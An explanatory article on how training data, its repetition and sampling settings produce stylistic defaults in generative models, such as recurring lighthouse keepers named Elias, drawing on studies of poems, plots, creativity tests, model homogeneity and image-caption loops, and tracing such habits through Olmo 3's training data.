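# How Training Data and Its Repetition Shape the Default Style of Generative Models

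## What a stylistic default is and how training creates one

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large collection of text or images and uses them to produce new text or images. Many requests leave most of the result open, and models tend to fill in the rest in the same few ways. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent the prompt "write a story" to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small language model from Google, and it returned a tale about Elias, who had kept a lighthouse for forty years. The name and the lighthouse kept turning up in stories from other companies' models too.

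A stylistic default is a feature of form or content that a model produces far more often than human authors do when the prompt doesn't specify it. The word "said" appears in most stories, but it is not a default if the model uses it only as often as novelists do.

A style that the user asked for is not a default. If the prompt asks for a sea story with a lonely hero, a lighthouse is an ordinary way to fulfil the request. The distinction is sometimes unclear, because a prompt can favour certain choices without naming them. For example, "write a bedtime story" already favours small animals and happy endings.

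Memorization, in which a model reproduces a training passage or image exactly or nearly so, is also different from a stylistic default. A model could write a thousand lighthouse stories without repeating a sentence from its training data, because it is repeating a choice of story elements, such as the setting.

The word "preference" is more misleading. A person who prefers tea would choose it again, could perhaps give a reason, and might mind going without. A default is only a frequency, measured by counting outputs. Counting can't show whether anything in the model favours lighthouses in the way a person might. The term "preference data" refers to the preferences of the judge who compared two answers, not those of the model later trained on the judgments.

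### Next-token prediction and the frequency-matching baseline

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any text so far (the context), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, the software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower a score called the cross-entropy loss. For one context c it is

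L(c) = − Σₓ q(x | c) · log p(x | c)

where q(x | c) is the share of cases in the training text in which token x follows c, and p(x | c) is the probability that the model gives to x.

Suppose a corpus contains the phrase "the keeper's name was" 100 times, followed by Thomas 60 times, Anna 30 times and Elias 10 times. A model that predicts these names with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has an average loss of 0.90, using natural logarithms. A model that gives Thomas 90% and the other two names 5% each has an average loss of 1.26. Its lower loss on the Thomas cases doesn't make up for its higher loss on the rest.

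Predictions have the lowest loss when they match the corpus's own proportions. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the general reason: the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that minimizing cross-entropy against a corpus selects the same parameters as maximum likelihood, an older statistical method that chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable.

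This gives a baseline in which output frequency equals training frequency. A perfect learner would name the keeper Elias in 10% of its stories because the corpus does so 10% of the time. Such a learner can still have defaults. If the corpus has more lighthouse keepers than human authors would write for the same prompt, the learner's output will too. If the output has more of them than the corpus does, the excess must come from a failure to learn the proportions, a training stage that does not aim to match them, or the sampling settings.

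Repetition changes q because the loss counts every copy of a passage. If the ten Elias passages appear seven times each and the other 90 once, Elias follows in 70 of 160 cases, and the probability the perfect learner gives Elias rises from 10% to about 44%. For such a learner, repetition is another way to change the composition of the data. A real network may respond differently to seven copies of one passage than to seven different passages.

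Real models also miss the optimum because of imperfect optimization, limited data and the limited range of functions that a network can express, as *A Mathematical Exploration* notes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also describes a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model always predicts the next token from real text, but in use it continues its own output, so small errors can build up. Still, a model must give some probability to nearly everything in the reference text to achieve low loss, so this objective does not reward erasing rare names.

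### What each training stage uses

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data for every stage of training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used about 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedias. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers first removed repetition by deleting exact copies, near-copies and recurring boilerplate, which cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

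They then deliberately reintroduced repetition by sorting the remaining pages by topic and quality score and repeating the best ones. One example curve discards the bottom 40% and repeats the top 5% seven times. The quality score comes from a classifier whose positive examples include chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from Reddit. The repeated text may therefore lean towards the style of an assistant's answers, though this is an inference from the classifier's examples.

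They chose the topic mix by training many small models on different proportions and predicting which mix would do best on benchmark tasks, without accounting for variety in fiction. The resulting mix gave far more weight to science and software than those subjects have on the web.

This work produces a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant. The label is a little loose for Olmo 3, because its base model was also trained on a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data that included assistant-style text, with instructions and answers as well as written-out reasoning.

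The stages after pretraining are together called post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. This teaches the model to treat an open request such as "Write a story" as an instruction to follow. On the web, the same phrase may well be the heading of a school worksheet, with no story after it. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) left the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model out of its comparison because the model did not produce coherent stories.

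SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss, so the frequency-matching rule still applies, but q now describes a much smaller and more uniform collection. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. At this stage, composition largely means whose answers the set contains. For example, if the models that generated Think's examples both tend to open stories at dusk, a model that fits those examples perfectly will tend to do the same.

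Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer that a human or a model judge preferred. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, on about 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct. The two sets drew on the same pool of prompts, so repetition here can also mean reusing the same prompts. Because the loss depends on the margin between two answers, it no longer trains the model to match frequencies in the data. Karouzos and colleagues describe the method as "mode-seeking", meaning that it tends to concentrate probability on the most likely answers. The composition of the data affects the model through the choice of pairs and the judge's preferences.

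Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't use example answers. The model writes its own, a reward function scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that score well. For Think, Olmo 3's developers used about 105,000 prompts and mainly rewarded results that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that passes its tests. Developers control the composition of the training data by choosing prompts and rewards, but repetition now depends partly on the model. The kinds of answers it already writes often are scored often, and a kind of story too rare to appear in the samples cannot earn a reward.

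### Temperature

A user or developer can change how the software draws tokens without changing the model. The main control is temperature, a number t that reshapes the learned probabilities before each draw. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives,

p_t(x) = p(x)^(1/t) / Σ_y p(y)^(1/t)

A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, while lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it. In the keeper's case, the names stay in the same order at every temperature, but their probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at a temperature of 2.

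Temperature has a limited effect because it acts on a distribution that training has already fixed. If post-training has left the name Elias with a 99% probability and one other name with the remaining 1%, a temperature of 2 still gives Elias about 91%. That temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely throughout the rest of the text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) noted that lower temperatures improve quality but reduce diversity.

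Thennal D K and Hatzel tested this on successive Olmo 3 checkpoints. An automatic judge saw a reference story and two candidates, one of them by the same model as the reference, and chose the candidate with the closer narrative. Self-similarity is how often the judge chose the same model's story, so 50% would mean that a model's stories resemble each other no more than they resemble the alternatives. For the SFT checkpoint, self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. After preference training, temperature made little difference. Top-p, a setting that restricts each draw to the most probable tokens, also had no consistent effect. An older paper, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), tested one model on one prompt, "Write a story.", at seven temperatures up to 2.0. It also found no gain in diversity at the high end.

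### How to measure variety

The simplest way to measure a stylistic default is to count how often a word appears in generated text, usually per million words, and compare that rate with the rate in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno found that "Elias" was about 900 times as common in generated stories as in contemporary novels. The ratio is easy to check, but it depends on which human writing is used for comparison, and this method misses habits that researchers didn't think to look for.

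A second measure compares the vocabulary of two outputs: divide the number of distinct words they share by the number that occur in either. It works well for near-copies and badly for plots. Take these two miniature stories:

> Elias kept the lighthouse. One stormy night he found a letter from his lost daughter and lit the lamp.

> Mara repaired clocks. During heavy rain she discovered her vanished brother's diary, then rang the tower bell.

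The two texts have 34 distinct words between them and share only "the", an overlap of 0.03. But they have the same plot, in which a solitary worker in bad weather finds something written by a missing relative and answers with a signal.

Embedding similarity is meant to detect outputs that tell the same story in different words. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and the score measures how close two lists are. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each creative-writing prompt and measured both wording variety and embedding similarity. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the score for wording variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By these measures, the stories became more varied in wording but closer in meaning. A third test,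 which looks for contradictions between outputs, still rated the stories as logically distinct, so they were not identical in every event.

General-purpose embeddings may also pick up tone or subject instead of plot, so Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 break each story down into themes, actions and outcomes before computing the embeddings. The resulting choices agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on 100 comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time. The method did worst on which of two models' stories was closer to a human one, where it agreed with people only half the time, though on just 11 comparisons.

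Wu and Farnia (2026) tested the frequency-matching baseline in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* They took three- to five-token openings from the training data of three open model families and compared the real continuations with generated ones. Their score, also based on embeddings, estimates the effective number of distinguishable continuations after accounting for the opening. For OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the training text scored 339 and plain sampling at the learned probabilities scored 297, a shortfall of 12%. Always choosing the most likely token lowered the score to 219. For the other two families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, plain sampling fell about 8% short. The gap persisted with longer passages but shrank with longer openings, which constrain the continuation more. Raising the temperature until the variety score matched that of the training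 text did not restore the original distribution.

Pretrained models therefore already produce a somewhat narrower range of text than their data contains, before any training as assistants. This finding needs some care, because *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites earlier work in which models' uncertainty about each next token rose above its proper level as the generated text grew longer. Both results may hold, since uncertainty about the next token is different from spread of meaning. Continuing a few words of web text is also a much more constrained task than writing a story from scratch.

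### Image generators

Text-to-image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. In the common diffusion method, training adds random noise to a picture and teaches the model to remove it, with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The caption serves as the context, and the training pictures determine whatever the caption leaves out, such as the light, the palette or the age of the people shown. If most training pictures captioned "a wedding" show a white dress, a model that accurately reproduces the patterns in its data will mostly produce white dresses for that caption.

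Wu and Farnia also found that generated pictures were less varied than real ones. Across 20,000 samples, real photographs from the captioned collection MS-COCO scored 40.5 on their measure of variety, while pictures that the generator SDXL made from MS-COCO captions scored 30.3. MS-COCO is not SDXL's training set, so this compares the generator with human pictures but does not test frequency matching. Their experiment with generators that produce a picture for a category label comes closer to such a test, because it used the training images of ImageNet, the standard collection for such models, as the reference. The real images were again more varied.

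## Surveys of model output: how narrow the defaults are

Most of the evidence for stylistic defaults comes from studies in which researchers send models many open-ended requests and count what recurs in the answers. They don't need the training data for this, so they can study commercial models as well as open ones.

### A million poems

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected about 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and came from families such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's Ministral. All of them had been post-trained.

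To get a wide range of requests, Matthews and Hamilton combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics from the Poetry Foundation's online collection of English verse. This gave 3,720 pairs, such as a haiku about incarceration. They had 19 models each write a request for every pair, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording. They then sent all 70,680 requests to each of the 16 poem-writing models.

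Their first measure, Jaccard similarity, is the vocabulary overlap described earlier for the two miniature stories, restricted to content words. For poems i and j it is

J(i, j) = |Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ| / |Wᵢ ∪ Wⱼ|

where Wᵢ is the set of distinct content words in poem i. Two haiku about incarceration from the study, the first by OLMo 3.1 and the second by Llama 3.2, have these content words:

- cold, stone, walls, confine, years, stretch, thin, silent, cells, hope, whispers, softly
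- cold, steel, walls, confine, shadows, dance, floor, freedom's, distant, dream

They share three of 19 words, so J is 3/19, or about 0.16. The measure ignores word order and counts "stone" and "steel" as different words with no similarity, although the first lines differ only in that word.

Matthews and Hamilton averaged J over all pairs of poems that one model wrote for the same form and topic. Haiku had the highest average, 0.159, so a typical pair overlapped about as much as the two above. Couplets had the lowest, 0.082. They are also short, so brevity alone doesn't explain the haiku score. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.096 for OLMo 3.1 to 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen3 models. All of these were higher than the averages for randomly mixed forms or models, but the paper gives no score for human poems on this measure.

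Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Other words were common in only one model family. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, used "quiet" in 66% of its poems.

Opening phrases recurred too. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS began 7.9% with "in the hush". Many models added titles without being asked, and 11 models together produced 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

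To measure concentration across the whole vocabulary, Matthews and Hamilton ranked each model's content words by the number of poems that contained them. The top 1% of words accounted for 46% to 62% of all occurrences, with each word counted once per poem. In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the figure was about 25%.

### Why "lazy", and compared with whom

The paper's title refers to the difference between what the models usually wrote and what they occasionally wrote. Even the model with the fewest rhymes, Qwen3 4B, rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. Gemma 3 27B produced 20,077 pairs. Yet the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton describe the models as lazy because they have a large stock of words and rhymes but rarely use most of it. If they are right, getting a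 model to use more of that stock is a separate problem from teaching it to rhyme.

"Lazy" is a reasonable name for a skewed distribution, but the model isn't saving effort, since writing "light" takes about as much computation as writing a rarer word of the same length.

The long tail of rare words is also weaker evidence of ability than its size suggests. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, so something that happens once in 10,000 poems would turn up about seven times. The 248 topics must also have brought in many rare words by themselves. Some of the rarest items are mistakes. Qwen models used "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and GPT-OSS left fragments such as "eting" by splitting "fleeting" with a dash. Matthews and Hamilton did not rate the poems' quality, so their counts don't show whether a model can use its rare rhymes well.

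Matthews and Hamilton note that their baseline collection of human poems is far smaller than the generated one, that it isn't balanced by form or topic, and that published poetry probably represents the high end of human ability. The difference in size distorts the comparison because a bigger collection contains more distinct words, most of them rare, so its top 1% includes more words. If one collection has 10,000 distinct words and another has 50,000, the top 1% is 100 words in the first and 500 in the second. Those 500 will usually cover more of the text, so part of the gap between 25% and 46–62% would appear even if the models wrote exactly like the human poets. A sample of 1,442 poems from each model would have made a fairer comparison.

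### Plots

Word counts can miss repeated plots, as the two miniature stories showed. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) looked for them by giving GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 he said the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. A reader who saw only one continuation could not notice the repetition.

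Xu and colleagues turned this observation into a measure called the Sui Generis score. They cut a story into short segments and, after each segment, had a model write 20 alternative continuations of the story so far. GPT-4 then judged whether the plot of a later segment appeared in those continuations. The score for segment i is

SGᵢ = − Σⱼ λʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λʲ

where j runs from 1 to i − 1 and pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations written after segment j that contain segment i's plot. The constant λ is 0.9, which gives more weight to continuations from early in the story. If a model arrives at the same event after seeing only the opening, that event is especially predictable. With natural logarithms, a segment whose plot appears in half of the continuations at every point scores 0.69, and one that appears in 1 of 20 scores 3.0.

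The test covered 50 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, and stories that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. The human stories scored much higher than the models' stories, by more than 6 points for Llama 3. When Xu and colleagues also scored Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations on 40 of the prompts, the scores rose only slightly, by 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories. Two models from different companies were therefore using many of the same plot elements.

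GPT-4 was a reasonably reliable judge in a small check. On 20 pairs of plot segments, its answers correlated at 0.85 with the average judgment of four people, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity.

Xu and colleagues scored each human story against a model's continuations, not against other people's stories. A high score therefore shows that the model rarely produces what the author wrote. It can't show how varied human plots are, because the study didn't ask 100 people to continue Kafka's story. The test between models does rule out the trivial explanation that any story by a different writer would score high.

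### Tests with people on both sides

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared people with one another. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to language models. The main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer. In the Alternative Uses Task, respondents list creative uses for a common object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next one that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

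Wenger and Kenett scored the originality of each set of answers, then measured how far apart different respondents' answers were. The distance is 1 minus the similarity between the answers' embeddings, so a higher number means more variety in the group.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
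| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as people when scored individually, but their answers were much more like one another than people's were. Part of this gap may come from phrasing. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the Alternative Uses Task, the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.14 but remained statistically significant. A system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that asked for bold ideas and promised $200 for the highest score raised the distance between models to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

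Some of the 102 people might have used a chatbot to answer, which would probably have made the human answers more alike and the measured gap too small. Wenger and Kenett also checked their human results against data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common, and found roughly similar variety.

This is the best human comparison among these surveys, but it applies to short lists, not stories or poems. It also compares a few models with a crowd, and one person who took the same test 50 times might repeat themselves often.

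### Similarity between models, and what counts as high

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested a much wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each from 25 models, at a temperature of 1.0. They found high intra-model repetition: in 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. They call this inter-model homogeneity and consider it the more serious problem, because switching to another model would not help much. Two Qwen models even wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

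By comparison, answers to different queries had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, and so will score far above answers to unrelated questions. They instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.

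Some of the effect remains after this correction. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about 61% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure for random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each answer. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with some answers counted in both shares because they offered several metaphors. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.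 Based on these labels, one image dominates and many others appear rarely. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so metaphors about other topics are probably more varied.

Even at 90%, the river metaphor may not be a stylistic default. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and if they chose it just as often when asked for a metaphor, the models would only be matching human usage. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowd workers in a small pilot to test this, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

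### One shared default or one for each model

The poem counts contain both patterns, since all 16 models overused "light" but only Gemma overused "plea". Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separated the two more systematically. They compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts with 25 different measures, and for each measure calculated

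N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance between answers by different models, and D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 when another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 when it is no closer than a random answer.

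N was highest for embedding similarity, at 0.905, and was 0.341 for a measure of shared word sequences. It was lowest for the stock phrases that open and close an answer, at 0.115 and 0.101. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models' answers are similar in meaning but differ in wording.

The high value for embeddings needs the same caution as the figures in *Artificial Hivemind*, because it depends partly on how distant random answers are. The embedding distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. On this measure too, a model's answers were clearly closer to one another than to those of other models. Qiu and colleagues advise using N only to rank the measures. In their test with 90 pairs of answers, embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of similar meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched individual sentences.

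The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used sentence embeddings on three years of model releases and found a significant fall in variety. Qiu and colleagues compared five model families from 2024 to 2026 and also found a fall, of 10%, in the embedding distance between models. But the distance based on matched sentences rose by 9.6%, and models' closing phrases became much more distinct. Over the same period, answers from any one model became more alike on most measures. The models differed in size and design from year to year, so these trends don't show what changed in training.

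The evidence suggests that models share defaults for broad content but differ in their default wording. Different models often produce the same image or plot turn, each with its own stock phrases. Some word choices are shared too, such as "light", which nearly every model overuses. Model family seems to matter less for content than for wording. In Wenger and Kenett's study, five Llama models were, on average, as similar to one another as models from different companies were.

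### Loops of pictures and captions

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) surveyed image output in a different way, by connecting the image generator SDXL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. SDXL made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture, SDXL made the next picture from that description alone, and the cycle repeated. One starting prompt, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), was about someone alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language.

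Hintze and colleagues ran 700 such loops for 100 rounds each, at seven temperature settings. The starting prompts were diverse, but the loops ended in 12 dominant motifs, including palatial interiors and stormy lighthouses. Fortune (2026) describes the end points more broadly as moody cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports the same pattern with four image generators and four captioning models, and with longer starting prompts. When the researchers extended some loops to as many as 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 but sometimes switched abruptly to another generic motif hundreds of rounds later.

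A loop can turn a weak tendency into a near certainty, so these results don't show how often SDXL draws a lighthouse when someone asks for a single picture. Each caption leaves out details, the generator replaces them with likely ones, and the next caption treats the replacements as part of the scene. If a picture had a 3% chance of becoming a lighthouse in each round and never changed back, 95% of the loops would show lighthouses after 100 rounds. The real motifs are not quite so permanent, but the example shows why the final pictures greatly exaggerate the bias of a single step. They also combine the biases of two models, because the generator works only from what the captioner mentions.

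### Possible causes

Hintze suspects that the image motifs come largely from the training pictures, because people tend to photograph the same kinds of things. This is plausible, but the loops don't test it. A captioning model that describes every large building as "grand" could push the pictures toward palaces even if palaces were rare in the generator's training set.

The text surveys have the same difficulty. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorization, contamination and generalization as possible causes, and leave the question to later research. Contamination here includes training data written by other models. If two companies' models produce the same plot, they may have learned it from the same web pages, from one older model's answers, or from judges with similar tastes.

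The source of a habit is easier to narrow down when only one model family has it. Gemma's "plea" probably reflects something particular to Google's training, but the count doesn't show which stage of training introduced it. Matthews and Hamilton tested only post-trained models, so they had no base models for comparison. Of the families they studied, only OLMo has public training data that a researcher could search for the source of a habit.

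## Tracing habits back to training records

Hamilton and Mimno ran such a search on the lighthouse stories. They first counted the words repeated by four models, including Olmo, and then looked for those words in published novels, web text and Olmo 3's post-training data.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and Olmo's 7-billion-parameter thinking model. Hamilton and Mimno sent each model five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times per request. The resulting 20,000 stories contain 12.8 million words. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models so that their budget would cover more stories. They say larger models from the same families behave similarly, but give no figures.

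Another language model then picked out the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least two of the four models used, which left 663. A changepoint analysis, which looks for sharp breaks in a ranked list, separated the 11 most common words from the rest. At least one of these core words appears in 88.3% of the stories.

"Lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. The core names are "Elias" (26.5%), "Mara" (16.7%) and "Elara" (13.1%). The other six core words are professions such as clockmaker, librarian and mayor, each appearing in 1.9% to 6.6% of the stories.

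The 88.3% figure means little by itself, because the most common words in a set of stories are bound to score high when counted in those same stories. A comparison with human writing is more informative. In 272,600 stories posted to a Reddit writing forum, "lighthouse" appears in 0.09% and "Elias" in 0.02%. However, the Reddit writers usually started from a prompt with a premise, which leaves less room for a default setting than "Write a story" does.

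The combined percentages also hide large differences between the models. Each name comes mostly from one model. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, while Claude used it only 9 times. GPT-5.4-Mini's usual name was Mara, and Olmo's was Elara. The lighthouse setting is a default that all four models share, but Claude used it most, and 56% of its stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

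### From novels to post-training data

If the models were imitating published fiction, the core words should be common there. Hamilton and Mimno checked CONLIT, a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels in English with about 287 million words. "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in CONLIT, compared with 2,428 in the generated stories.

Hamilton and Mimno next examined Olmo 3's pretraining data, in which 33 million documents are labeled "literature". Some of those documents discuss fiction without being fiction, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart. In a test on 400 passages, it identified 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of what it marked as fiction was something else. In the web documents it marked as fiction, "Elias" appears 4.0 times per million words.

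The same classifier found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. In these stories, the rate for "Elias" rises to 52.7 per million words, about 20 times the rate in novels but still far below the rate in the output. The table gives rates per million words for some of the core words.

| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Olmo 3's post-training stories | Stories by Olmo | Stories by all four models |
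|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| librarian | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 304 | 68 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 96 |

Hamilton and Mimno mainly compare the training data with the combined output of all four models. Only Olmo learned from this data, so its own stories make a fairer comparison. "Elias" is 17 times as common in Olmo's stories as in the post-training stories, compared with 46 times for the combined output. The ratio varies widely by word. It is 194 for "lighthouse" but only 4 for "Mara", and "conductor" is rarer in Olmo's stories than in the ones it trained on.

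Elara is the most common of the three names in the post-training stories, followed by Elias and then Mara. Olmo's output has the same order but much wider gaps. Elara leads Elias by 2 to 1 in the data and by 7 to 1 in the output. A low temperature would widen the gaps in the same way. But three names are a very small sample, and the professions don't keep the same order. The most common core profession is "mayor" in the training stories but "keeper" in Olmo's.

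"Elara" is also a clue to where the post-training stories came from. The name is almost absent from the human writing that Hamilton and Mimno checked, with only three of the 272,600 Reddit stories using it, but it is ten times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training stories. Other models wrote most of the answers that Olmo 3 learned from in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so Olmo probably picked up the name from them. If so, this explains how the habit reached Olmo but not where it started, and the older models' training data is not public.

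### Rare in the data, but perhaps not for the prompt

Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories (just under 4%) contain any of the 11 core words. That count overstates the number of lighthouse stories, because it also includes stories about a baker or a mayor. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of data had a disproportionate influence.

They also divided the stories by training stage:

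| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The counts by stage add up to 3,010. The paper doesn't explain the small difference from 3,053.)

The rising share is only weak evidence that the later stages strengthened the habit. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the DPO pairs. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs wouldn't generally train the model to favor lighthouses. In RL the model learns from its own answers, so a story in the RL data isn't necessarily one that the model learned to imitate. SFT still supplied more than two thirds of the core stories.

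The share also varies a lot by dataset. Roughly three quarters of the stories came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and datasets based on it. Only 2.6% of those stories contained a core word. The share was 20.4% in a set of 1,650 stories from prompts with several constraints.

This variation matters because a model learns how often a word appears in a particular context, not in the data as a whole. Many WildChat users asked for fan fiction about characters they named, so Elias would be unlikely to appear in those stories. Suppose 500 of the 78,958 stories answered a bare request such as "Write a story", and 300 of these contained a core word. Core words could still appear in under 4% of all the stories, but a model that matched frequencies perfectly would use one in 60% of its answers to such requests.

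Hamilton and Mimno's search rules out the simplest explanation, that Olmo writes about lighthouses because most of its training stories do. Olmo could still be matching how often lighthouses appear in answers to bare requests, a share they don't report. When they sorted the post-training stories into ten topics by vocabulary, they found lighthouse stories spread across the topics but most concentrated in generic fiction, which is roughly where answers to bare requests would be.

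These words also appeared in Olmo's pretraining data. At 2 to 4 mentions per million words, a pretraining corpus of trillions of words contains "Elias" millions of times. Some of those mentions refer to real people, but the model had certainly learned the name before post-training. The post-training stories could have just taught Olmo when to use it.

A direct test would remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and count the lighthouses again. Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain a model, so their evidence is a comparison of frequencies. Even this comparison is impossible for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4-Mini, because their developers don't publish the training data. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably used similar preference data, which would explain the shared lighthouse, but this is an assumption.

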